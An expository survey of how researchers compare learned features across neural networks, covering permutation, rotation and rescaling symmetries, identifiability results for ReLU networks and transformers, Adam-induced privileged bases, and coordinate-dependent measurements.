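# Comparing Learned Features Across Neural Networks: Symmetries and Non-Identifiability

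## What does it mean to say that two networks have learned the same feature?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights that connect the units but doesn't specify what any particular unit should respond to, so people have to find that out afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies of language networks that found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in this or a similar way.

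Two networks can compute exactly the same function even though their internal values differ, because some changes to the weights cancel out before the output. Whether two networks count as sharing a feature therefore depends on which internal differences researchers choose to ignore.

### Units, directions and latents

To compare two networks, a researcher feeds both the same inputs and records the activations of one layer in a separate table for each network, with one row per input and one column per unit. Most of the methods surveyed in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) start from this table, called the representation matrix. Each row gives an input's position in activation space, which has one dimension per unit, and each column gives one unit's responses to all the inputs. Row 7 represents the same input in both tables, but there is no reason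 for column 7 in one to correspond to column 7 in the other, and the tables may have different numbers of columns.

In practice, "feature" can mean a single unit, a direction, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (described below). A direction is a list of weights, one per unit, used to score an input by taking a weighted sum of its activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) groups all three together because each assigns a single number to every input. Researchers disagree about what more the word should require. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat a feature as simply a subspace of activation space and leave experiments to determine whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

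Individual units have a special role only in some layers. Many layers apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each unit separately. This distinguishes the units' axes from other directions, so the layer is said to have a privileged basis. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. To a first approximation, nothing there treats the axes differently from any rotation of them, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful.

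A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and looks for a direction that separates the two classes. The simplest method is to subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, the network may not use it, since a layer can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

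A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions,

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,$$

where most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any given input. Training balances the error of this reconstruction against a penalty or limit on the active coefficients. Each latent $j$ has an encoder row, which sets when it fires, and a decoder direction $d_j$, which it adds when it does. There are usually several times more latents than units. They are not just the units under another name: *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports almost no resemblance in meaning between a random set of latents and their best-matching neurons.

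A seed is the random number that sets a training run's starting weights and often the order of its data. Two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds are the cleanest pair to compare, because they differ only by chance. The latents an SAE learns also depend on the seed used to train it.

### Why findings need to carry over

For an auditor, the reason is largely to save work. A company may use a probe to flag dangerous requests, but the probe's weights are defined for the units of one model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes how a new model can require collecting labelled activations again, choosing a layer, and fitting and validating another probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tries to avoid this work by rotating probes from one language model into the coordinates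 of another, using 600 unlabelled sentences to find the rotation. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On three tasks about the prompt itself, such as whether it was unsafe, the rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance performance of probes built on the new model.

The transferred probes did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, scoring 0.71 against 0.78 for the new model's own probe. This was partly because the models do not give in to the user on the same prompts, so the property being predicted differed between them. Alpman and Altun concede that training a new probe takes little compute and usually works better when the original labelled texts are still available. Transfer is most useful in practice when those texts are private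 or lost.

Whether networks learn the same features matters to interpretability researchers more broadly, because a finding that holds for only one training run is of little use to anyone studying another. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks learn the same algorithms but represent them differently, from strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. They judge that there is less evidence for strong universality. If features do recur across networks, researchers can reuse much of their labelling work. *SharedSAE* (2026) builds one dictionary across four language models. In it, a latent for the word "free" fires about 50 times per 100,000 tokens (word pieces), and its fifteen strongest activations fall on the same fifteen places in the text in all four models, so a label written for one model also works for the others.

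### A running example: two units and a rotation

Take four inputs that carry two independent properties, $a$ and $b$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. They might be sentences, with $a$ marking whether the sentence is a question and $b$ whether it is polite. Network A has two units, which store $a$ and $b$ directly. Network B stores the same four points turned by 45 degrees, so its units hold $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$. With the inputs in the order $(+,+)$, $(+,-)$, $(-,+)$, $(-,-)$, the representation matrices are

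$$X_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_B=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\0&-\sqrt2\\0&\sqrt2\\-\sqrt2&0\end{pmatrix}=X_A\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

No unit of B matches a unit of A. Every unit here has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between $a$ and B's first unit is the average of $a(a+b)/\sqrt2$. Since $a^2$ is always 1 and $ab$ averages to 0, the correlation is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The other three pairs have correlations of the same size, one of them negative. B's first unit is high for polite questions, low for impolite statements and zero for everything else, so someone who inspected it alone would probably not describe it as a question detector.

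B still contains all the information about $a$ and $b$. Subtracting its second unit from its first and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $a$, and adding the two and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $b$. A linear probe can therefore recover both properties without error from either network.

Something like this happens in real networks. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained from different seeds. For each unit, they estimated how much of its variation between images would reappear under a new seed. The estimate was 0.003 when they compared the copies unit by unit. They then used half of the test images to find a rotation that aligned the copies, and the estimate on the other half was 0.813. This high value shows that much of the apparent disagreement was a matter of coordinates. The low value alone would not show that the copies differed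 by a rotation, because Li and Ni compared each unit with the unit of the same number, and a simple reordering of the units would also have brought the estimate close to zero.

### Identifiable up to a group

In statistics a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. That is too much to ask of a hidden layer. If a training objective rates Networks A and B equally well, no amount of data will settle which of them training should produce, and the 45 degrees are not a fact about the inputs. The useful question is how much remains open. A representation is identifiable up to a group when any two solutions differ only by a transformation from a stated set, such as the rotations. ("Group" is the mathematician's word for a set of transformations that includes doing nothing and in which one can undo or combine any of them.)

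Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, make this usable by adding a tolerance $\epsilon$. For any two optimal training runs with representations $f$ and $f'$, some $T$ in the group must satisfy $\lVert f - T\circ f'\rVert \le \epsilon$. They call this statistical identifiability and distinguish it from structural identifiability, which also requires the representation to correspond to the real factors behind the data. Representations from different runs could match perfectly up to $T$ without corresponding to those factors.

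The groups that matter most are these, each with a matrix that multiplies the row $(a, b)$ from the right:

| Group | Example | $(a,b)$ becomes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $(b,\ a)$ | each unit's values, under a new number |
| Signed permutation | $\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $(b,\ -a)$ | each unit's values, up to sign |
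| Permutation with rescaling | $\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $(0.5b,\ -2a)$ | each unit's pattern of response, up to a factor |
| Orthogonal | $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}\right)$ | distances and angles between inputs |
| Invertible linear | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $(a,\ a+b)$ | whatever a linear probe can read |

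These groups are listed roughly from least to most freedom, but rotations and unequal rescalings are not ranked against each other, since neither group contains the other. Both contain the signed permutations, and the invertible linear maps contain all the other groups. In a layer of 4,096 units, a common width for language models, rescaling has 4,096 free parameters and rotation has about 8.4 million. Comparisons also tend to ignore a constant shift of all the points and a uniform change of scale.

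Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, describe the choice of a group of transformations as an assumption about which transformations preserve meaningful content. Mathematics alone doesn't settle that choice. Order and sign are the easiest to disregard. Nelson and colleagues remark, for example, that a coordinate for an object's position has no reason to run from left to right rather than right to left. Rotation is harder to disregard. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where a rotation would destroy the structure of interest. If the group is too large, a claim that two representations match has no content. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that once a layer has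 at least as many units as there are inputs, any two representations of full rank count as the same up to an invertible linear map.

### Five claims that sound alike

"Both networks have learned $a$" can mean at least five things. A third network, C, is useful here. Its units hold $(a, a+b)$, as shown in the last row of the table.

The least demanding definition is that both networks contain the same decodable information. A, B and C all meet it, because a linear probe can recover $a$ from each of them.

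A claim of same geometry is about how the inputs are arranged, which is what scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare. In A and B, the four points form a square with sides of length 2 and diagonals of about 2.83. In C, the square is sheared into a parallelogram with diagonals of 4.47 and 2, so C does not have the same geometry. The claim is about the whole set of points and does not involve $a$.

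One can also claim that the networks have the same direction after alignment. To test this, a researcher finds the rotation that best fits A's points to B's and checks whether it maps the direction for $a$ in A onto the direction for $a$ in B. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes this as the proper sense in which two seeds learn the same features. In the toy example, the claim follows from the matching geometry. In real networks the geometry matches only approximately, and a rotation that fits well overall can still misplace the direction for one property. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps fitted their unlabelled sentences better than a rotation did but transferred probes between networks less well.

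A feature that can be decoded from two models need not have the same direction in both. Bakker and Louizos described each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference inputs, which gives all models common coordinates, and trained probes to identify correct answers. Whether the models shared a direction for correctness depended on the questions. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.891 within a model and 0.725 on average when applied to another. On MMLU, a broad exam, they transferred with almost no loss (0.962 within a model and 0.959 across models).

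By a stricter standard, two networks share an individual feature if one unit or latent in the first has a counterpart in the second that responds to the same inputs. A and B have identical geometry but fail this standard at the level of units, where the correlations are only 0.71. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that measures unaffected by rotation are also insensitive to the tuning of single units. It also reports that such tuning recurs across networks more often than chance would predict, even in deep layers, so units in real networks are not always as thoroughly mixed as in the example. This is still much weaker than one-to-one correspondence.

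The last sense is having the same causal role, which depends on what later layers do with the feature. Suppose A's output is $a$. If B's next layer weights its two units by $(1/\sqrt2, -1/\sqrt2)$, B also outputs $a$. If the weights are $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$, B outputs $b$. B's representation matrix is the same in both cases and a probe for $a$ remains perfect, but in the second case changing $a$ inside B has no effect on the output. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues make this argument about refusal. Accurately predicting refusals from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but finding out whether the layer's activations influence refusal requires altering them. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested and does not establish that this is the only mechanism. A shared causal role also does not require the other kinds of agreement.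 Network C has a sheared geometry, but it outputs $a$, as A does, if its next layer reads only the first unit.

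## Which changes of coordinates leave a network's function unchanged?

In the running example, Network B's units are rotated by 45 degrees relative to Network A's, but both networks compute the same output if the weights in Network B's next layer undo the rotation. The operations between one weight matrix and the next mainly determine which changes of coordinates the surrounding weights can cancel.

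### Permutations, signs and scales

Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$h=\sigma(W_1x+b_1),\qquad y=W_2h+b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and acts on each unit separately. Activations are column vectors here. In a representation matrix each one is a row, so a change from $h$ to $Ah$ multiplies that matrix by $A^\top$ from the right.

If $\sigma$ were the identity, any invertible matrix $A$ would give a symmetry. Replacing $W_1$ by $AW_1$, $b_1$ by $Ab_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2A^{-1}$ would change the hidden activations from $h$ to $Ah$ but leave the output the same, because $A^{-1}A$ cancels. With a nonlinear activation function, $\sigma$ is applied between $A$ and $A^{-1}$, so they cancel only if $\sigma(Az) = A\sigma(z)$ for every $z$.

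Reordering the hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged if the rows of $W_1$, the entries of $b_1$ and the columns of $W_2$ are all reordered in the same way. This works because $\sigma$ acts identically on every unit, so $\sigma(Pz)=P\sigma(z)$ for any permutation matrix $P$. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ such orderings.

Sign flips require an odd activation function such as tanh, for which $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. Reversing the sign of a unit's bias and incoming weights reverses its activation, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels the change. ReLU is not odd, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so doubling a unit's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue these and other cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. They also point out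 that a deep network inherits the symmetries of all its parts, so each hidden layer can have its own permutation and scales.

### Intertwiner groups

A single definition covers all these cases. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define the intertwiner group of an activation function as

$$G_\sigma=\{A \text{ invertible}: \text{ some invertible } B \text{ satisfies } \sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\text{ for all }z\}.$$

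$A$ acts before the activation function and $B$ after it. Setting $z$ to each coordinate vector in turn gives $\sigma(A)=B\,\sigma(I)$, where $\sigma$ acts on every entry of the matrices, so $B=\sigma(A)\sigma(I)^{-1}$ whenever $\sigma(I)$ is invertible. The entries below come from Godfrey and colleagues, except for the tanh row, which follows from the sign flip above.

| Activation function | Allowed $A$ | Matching $B$ |
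|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | any invertible matrix | $A$ |
| Sigmoid, GELU | permutations | $A$ |
| tanh | signed permutations | $A$ |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | permutations with positive rescaling | $A$ |
| Gaussian bump, $e^{-x^2/2}$ up to a constant | signed permutations | $A$ without its signs |
| Power, $x^d$ with $d\ge2$ | permutations with non-zero rescaling | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ |

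In a deep network, we can replace each layer's weights $W_i$ with $A_iW_iB_{i-1}^{-1}$ and its bias $b_i$ with $A_ib_i$. The layer's activations change from $h_i$ to $B_ih_i$, but the network's output stays the same. Residual connections restrict the choice of matrices, because activations that are added together must be transformed by the same matrix.

Rotations are missing from the ReLU row because ReLU can merge two points that it would keep separate after a rotation. For example, ReLU sends both $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the two points counterclockwise by 45 degrees, ReLU sends them to about $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(1.41,0)$. No matrix $B$ applied after the original ReLU can reproduce both results, because it would have to map the single point $(1,0)$ to two different points.

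In an experiment on a small image classifier, Godfrey and colleagues multiplied the weights and biases entering one layer by a matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less when the matrix came from the ReLU group than when it was a random rotation.

The definition covers only linear maps, but biases sometimes make affine maps possible too. For example, the sigmoid satisfies $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$, so flipping the sign of its input replaces its output $h$ with $1-h$, which can be undone by changing the next layer's weights and bias.

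### When is a ReLU network identifiable?

Every change in the intertwiner group preserves the function, but other changes may preserve it too. The weights of a ReLU network are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if these two operations can produce every other set of weights that computes the same function in the same architecture. The corresponding result for tanh networks is decades old. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to permutations and sign flips.

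ReLU is harder to analyze because it discards everything below zero. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weight settings, meaning that sufficiently small changes to any setting in the set leave it identifiable. The functions such an architecture can compute therefore vary in as many independent ways as it has parameters, minus one for each hidden unit because its scale is free. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not show that most weight settings are identifiable.

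Many ReLU networks may have hidden symmetries at random initialisation. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) sampled 5,000 parameter settings for each of several small architectures. They counted how many settings had the largest possible number of independent ways to change the network's function, which they take as a sign that there are no hidden symmetries. At depth 4, the share rose from 25% to 66% as the width of the input and hidden layers increased from 5 to 15. At depth 6, it rose only from 1% to 5%. These networks are tiny and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained language models.

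*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) gives the simplest exception, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Nothing later depends on it, so its incoming weights can take any value. Grigsby and colleagues describe four other ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

- A unit may never switch on for any input, even after small changes to its weights.
- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active together, in which case the weight between them has no effect.
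- A later ReLU may flatten differences that earlier layers created.
- The activations entering a layer may lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so that several different weight vectors give the same result on all of them.

Only some of these matter for comparing features. If a unit never switches on, small changes to its weights leave its column in the representation matrix at zero. Changing the useless weight between two units, or substituting one interchangeable weight vector for another, also leaves the recorded activations unchanged. But a unit with no outgoing weights can have any activations, and so can the part of an earlier layer that a later ReLU sets to zero. Two networks could therefore compute the same function but have activations that no permutation or rescaling would match.

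Even when no unit can be removed without changing a network's function, permutation and rescaling may not be the only changes to the weights that preserve it. Grillo and Montúfar constructed an open set of networks for which other such changes exist. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that there is a complete classification for networks with one hidden layer, but no known general description for deeper ones.

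All these theorems assume that the networks compute exactly the same function, which separately trained networks rarely do. When Godfrey and colleagues connected separately trained networks using only permutations and rescalings, accuracy fell further than with unrestricted linear maps, so these symmetries probably do not explain all the differences between networks trained from different seeds.

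### Rotating a transformer

Let $h$ be the vector in a transformer's residual stream, with $d$ coordinates. Each attention or MLP block (an MLP block is an ordinary two-layer network inside the transformer) normalises this vector before its weight matrices read it. Many current language models use RMSNorm,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)},\qquad \mathrm{rms}(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2},$$

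where $\gamma$ is a list of learned gains, one per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gains are the only part of this formula that distinguishes the axes.

To rotate the stream, we first fold the gains into the weights by replacing each matrix $W$ that reads the normalised vector with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and setting the gains to 1. The normalisation now keeps only the direction of $h$, so for any orthogonal matrix $R$, normalising $Rh$ gives $R$ times the normalised $h$. We then replace each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$ and each matrix $O$ that writes to it with $RO$. The token embedding table counts as writing and the final output matrix as reading. The stream now carries $Rh$ in place of $h$ everywhere, and the calculations inside the blocks are unchanged.

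*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) demonstrates the cancellation for a single pair of layers in a few lines of code. *ARO* (2026) stresses that in a full transformer the same $R$ has to appear in the embeddings, every block and the output matrix, because all the blocks add to one shared vector. There is also no activation function directly after the normalisation, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one placed there would reduce the rotations to permutations.

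*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains are not folded into the adjacent weights, the allowed orthogonal matrices are exactly the signed permutations, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair. A rotation that mixed two coordinates with different gains would make the diagonal matrix of gains non-diagonal, which the RMSNorm formula can't represent. Folding the gains allows more changes of coordinates and preserves the function, but it changes the stored form of the model. Someone who wants to move a list of individual coordinates between models may need to keep the original form.

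LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the part of $h$ along the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$. After folding, a rotation therefore leaves the function unchanged only if it preserves this vector up to sign, $R\mathbf 1=\pm\mathbf 1$. For $d=4096$, this removes only 4,095 of about 8.4 million free parameters. With the gains left in place, LayerNorm allows only permutations and a sign flip of the whole stream, because flipping the sign of a single coordinate changes the average. Sweeney applied allowed relabellings to seven models, and the outputs changed by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by about 106.

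The order of the hidden units inside an MLP block is arbitrary, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes, but with GELU a rotation would change the network's function because the activation applies to each unit separately. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, each hidden value is the product of two numbers, only one of which goes through the activation function. The other can also change scale or sign without changing the network's function if the outgoing weights compensate.

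An attention head compares tokens through the dot product of a query $W_Qx_i$ and a key $W_Kx_j$. For any invertible $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $M^{-\top}W_K$ (the inverse transpose) leaves this product unchanged, provided nothing else acts on the queries and keys separately. The output matrix can likewise undo any invertible change to the head's values. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 16,384 free parameters in its queries and keys and as many again in its values, whatever coordinates the residual stream uses. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged.

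### How directions change with the coordinates

Suppose the activations at some layer change from $h$ to $Ah$. A steering vector $v$, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, has to become $Av$, because $A(h+v)=Ah+Av$. A probe behaves differently. Its new weights must give the same weighted sum from $Ah$ as the old weights $w$ gave from $h$. Since $w^\top h=(w^\top A^{-1})(Ah)$, the law is

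$$h\mapsto Ah,\qquad v\mapsto Av,\qquad w\mapsto A^{-\top}w.$$

In a sparse autoencoder, decoder directions transform like added vectors, and encoder rows transform like reading vectors. The difference between two class averages is a difference of activations, so it also transforms like an added vector, even if a researcher uses it as a probe.

A change of coordinates $A$ maps a steering vector $v$ to $Av$ and a probe $w$ to $A^{-\top}w$, so it preserves the product $w^\top v$, which is the change in the probe's reading when $v$ is added. It can change the cosine between two steering vectors. The inner product of $Au$ and $Av$ is $u^\top A^\top Av$, which equals $u^\top v$ for all $u$ and $v$ only if $A$ is orthogonal ($A^\top A=I$). Cosines are all preserved only if $A$ is a nonzero multiple of an orthogonal matrix. If $A$ is orthogonal, then $A^{-\top}=A$, so probes and steering vectors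 transform the same way and don't need to be distinguished.

Network C from the running example, whose units hold $(a,a+b)$, shows what happens otherwise. In Network A the vector $(1,0)$ both reads $a$ and raises it by one. C corresponds to $A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, and the two roles come apart:

| | In Network A | In Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that reads $a$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
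| Vector that reads $b$ | $(0,1)$ | $(-1,1)$ |
| Vector that raises $a$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| Vector that raises $b$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |

Raising $a$ by one in C raises both units, since both contain $a$. In A, the vectors for $a$ and $b$ are at right angles. In C, the cosine is 0.71 between the two added vectors and −0.71 between the two reading vectors. The two properties are independent in the data, but C's added vectors alone could make them look related, and its reading vectors alone could make them look opposed.

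Moving an adapter, a small trained update to a network's weights, into new coordinates can fail even if only the signs are wrong. Sweeney applied a known signed permutation to the coordinates of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, then moved an adapter that classifies the sentiment of short texts into the new coordinates. The adapter's accuracy was 0.945 before the move and 0.944 after it with the correct permutation and signs. With the correct permutation but no signs, accuracy was 0.523, about the same as without the adapter.

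### Why some axes stand out anyway

The intertwiner group of a ReLU layer reflects the layer's privileged basis. Godfrey and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly those matrices that map the set of positive half-axes to itself, so the allowed changes can only reorder the units and rescale each by a positive factor. They suggest that this may justify studying single units. In a ResNet-50 image classifier, rotating the activations reduced the number of units that matched a recognisable visual concept. Rotation did not reduce this number in a modified version without the activation function at that point.

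In trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other, even though the same reasoning implies that its axes should be no different from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would be roughly normally distributed. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3.

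LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, but the extreme values persisted when Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. They also found little sign that rounding error was responsible. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. A model trained with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the blocks learned as well as the original, but its extreme values appeared in the coordinates that the blocks used and not in the stream. This left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, as the main remaining candidate, although they did not consider this proven.

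Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, the update therefore depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries. If the gradient is $(3,1)$, Adam moves along $(1,1)$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about $(1.41,2.83)$, and Adam again moves along $(1,1)$. But rotating the original step by 45 degrees would give $(0,1.41)$, so the two runs move in different directions even though they start from the same function. Plain gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so its steps rotate with the coordinates.

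In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Adam also reached the same loss in about 16 times fewer steps, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of the axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) comes closer to isolating the cause. Its optimiser, OrthoAdam, keeps Adam's method but computes the running estimates in a rotated basis, and the extreme values almost disappear. *S2D* (2026) also cites work in which making Adam less adaptive reduced the extreme values. Together, these results are strong evidence that Adam is responsible for them.

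Adam also seems to benefit from the usual coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well after a random rotation of the whole parameter space. Elhage and colleagues trained rotated models successfully, but they rotated only the residual stream. Rotating the whole parameter space mixes weights from unrelated parts of the network, so the two results need not conflict.

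When a network is trained with Adam, the choice of coordinates can affect the function it learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both models in a pair started with the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one had the queries and keys of each head rotated. With SGD, the two models kept computing the same function up to rounding error, as they did with a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights. With ordinary Adam, they diverged at the first step. By the end of training, they differed by 56% in the matrix product that determines how a head compares tokens, which rotating the queries and keys does not change. Permutations and sign flips don't cause this divergence, because Adam's steps are permuted or flipped in the same way.

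A privileged axis is not necessarily meaningful. *From Attention to Activation* finds that the extreme coordinates seem to be the same for every input, and suggests that they do not correspond to any feature of the text.

### When a measurement depends on the coordinates

A measurement meant to describe what a model computes shouldn't change when someone rotates the residual stream and adjusts the weights to match. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applied this requirement to parallel analysis, a standard way of deciding how many principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) to keep. Parallel analysis shuffles each column of the representation matrix independently, which breaks the correlations between units. It then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data give.

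The method's result depends on the choice of coordinates, because each column it shuffles is a coordinate. Suppose a layer has two units and all the activations lie along a line, with a total variance of 2. If the line is the first axis, shuffling only changes the order of the values in the first column. The shuffled data still have a variance of 2 along that axis, so the real component does not exceed it, and the method keeps nothing. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit has a variance of 1 and the two are perfectly correlated. The real component still has a variance of 2, but shuffling destroys the correlation and leaves a variance of about 1 in every direction, so the method keeps one component, given enough inputs.

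If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the average covariance after shuffling is the diagonal of $S$ with zeros elsewhere. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of $S$, which are the variances of the principal components of the unshuffled activations, but it changes the diagonal and therefore the shuffled baseline they are compared against.

Karasan measured the effect in a pipeline that uses parallel analysis to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The study covered five language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. Applying five function-preserving transformations to each model and testing them on every dataset gave 75 comparisons. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the passages, and the judgement changed for 26%. The median change in the number of components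 was only 2, from a typical value of 39, but that was enough to alter many judgements. Repeating the shuffle with a new random seed, without any transformation, changed none of 1,200 judgements.

The full pipeline also rescales every coordinate to the same variance, and this rescaling depends on the axes. To separate the two effects, Karasan ran a control that only centred the data, so the transformation left the variances of the real components unchanged. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. Apart from rounding error, only the shuffled reference could have caused this.

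Karasan also proves that no other shuffling procedure would solve the problem. Suppose a procedure uses only the representation matrix, preserves the set of values in every column and rotates along with the data. It must then preserve the values along every direction, since a rotation can turn any direction into an axis. Those values determine the whole cloud of points, including its correlations, so the shuffled data has the same cloud as the original and can't serve as a baseline. Scores that depend only on inner products between activation vectors avoid the problem, because rotations preserve inner products. Two such scores separated passages with and without evidence about as well as the original score, with median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712 against 0.703.

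Everyone who downloads the same released model gets the same coordinates, so a second team repeating an analysis would not see this instability. It becomes a problem when researchers treat the count as a fact about what the model computes, or compare it between two models whose coordinates need not correspond.

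## How far do the data and the training objective determine a representation?

Separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, so whatever their representations share must come from what training made them agree on. For a classifier or a language model, that is the probability of each output given each input. Even two networks that give identical probabilities for every input can have different representations.

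### Models with the same output probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how much can differ in the last layer. Their result covers models that turn an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ with $M$ coordinates, keep a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$, and score each output by an inner product:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

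In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the final hidden vector and $g(y)$ is the row of the output matrix for token $y$. Ordinary image classifiers have the same form, and so do contrastive models, which learn to distinguish an input's true match from distractors.

The denominator is the same for every output, so it cancels when we compare two outputs:

$$\log p(y_1\mid x)-\log p(y_2\mid x)=\left(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\right)^\top f(x).$$

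Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. If we take $M$ pairs and put the difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$, the equations become

$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=A f'(x)\quad\text{with}\quad A=L^{-\top}L'^\top.$$

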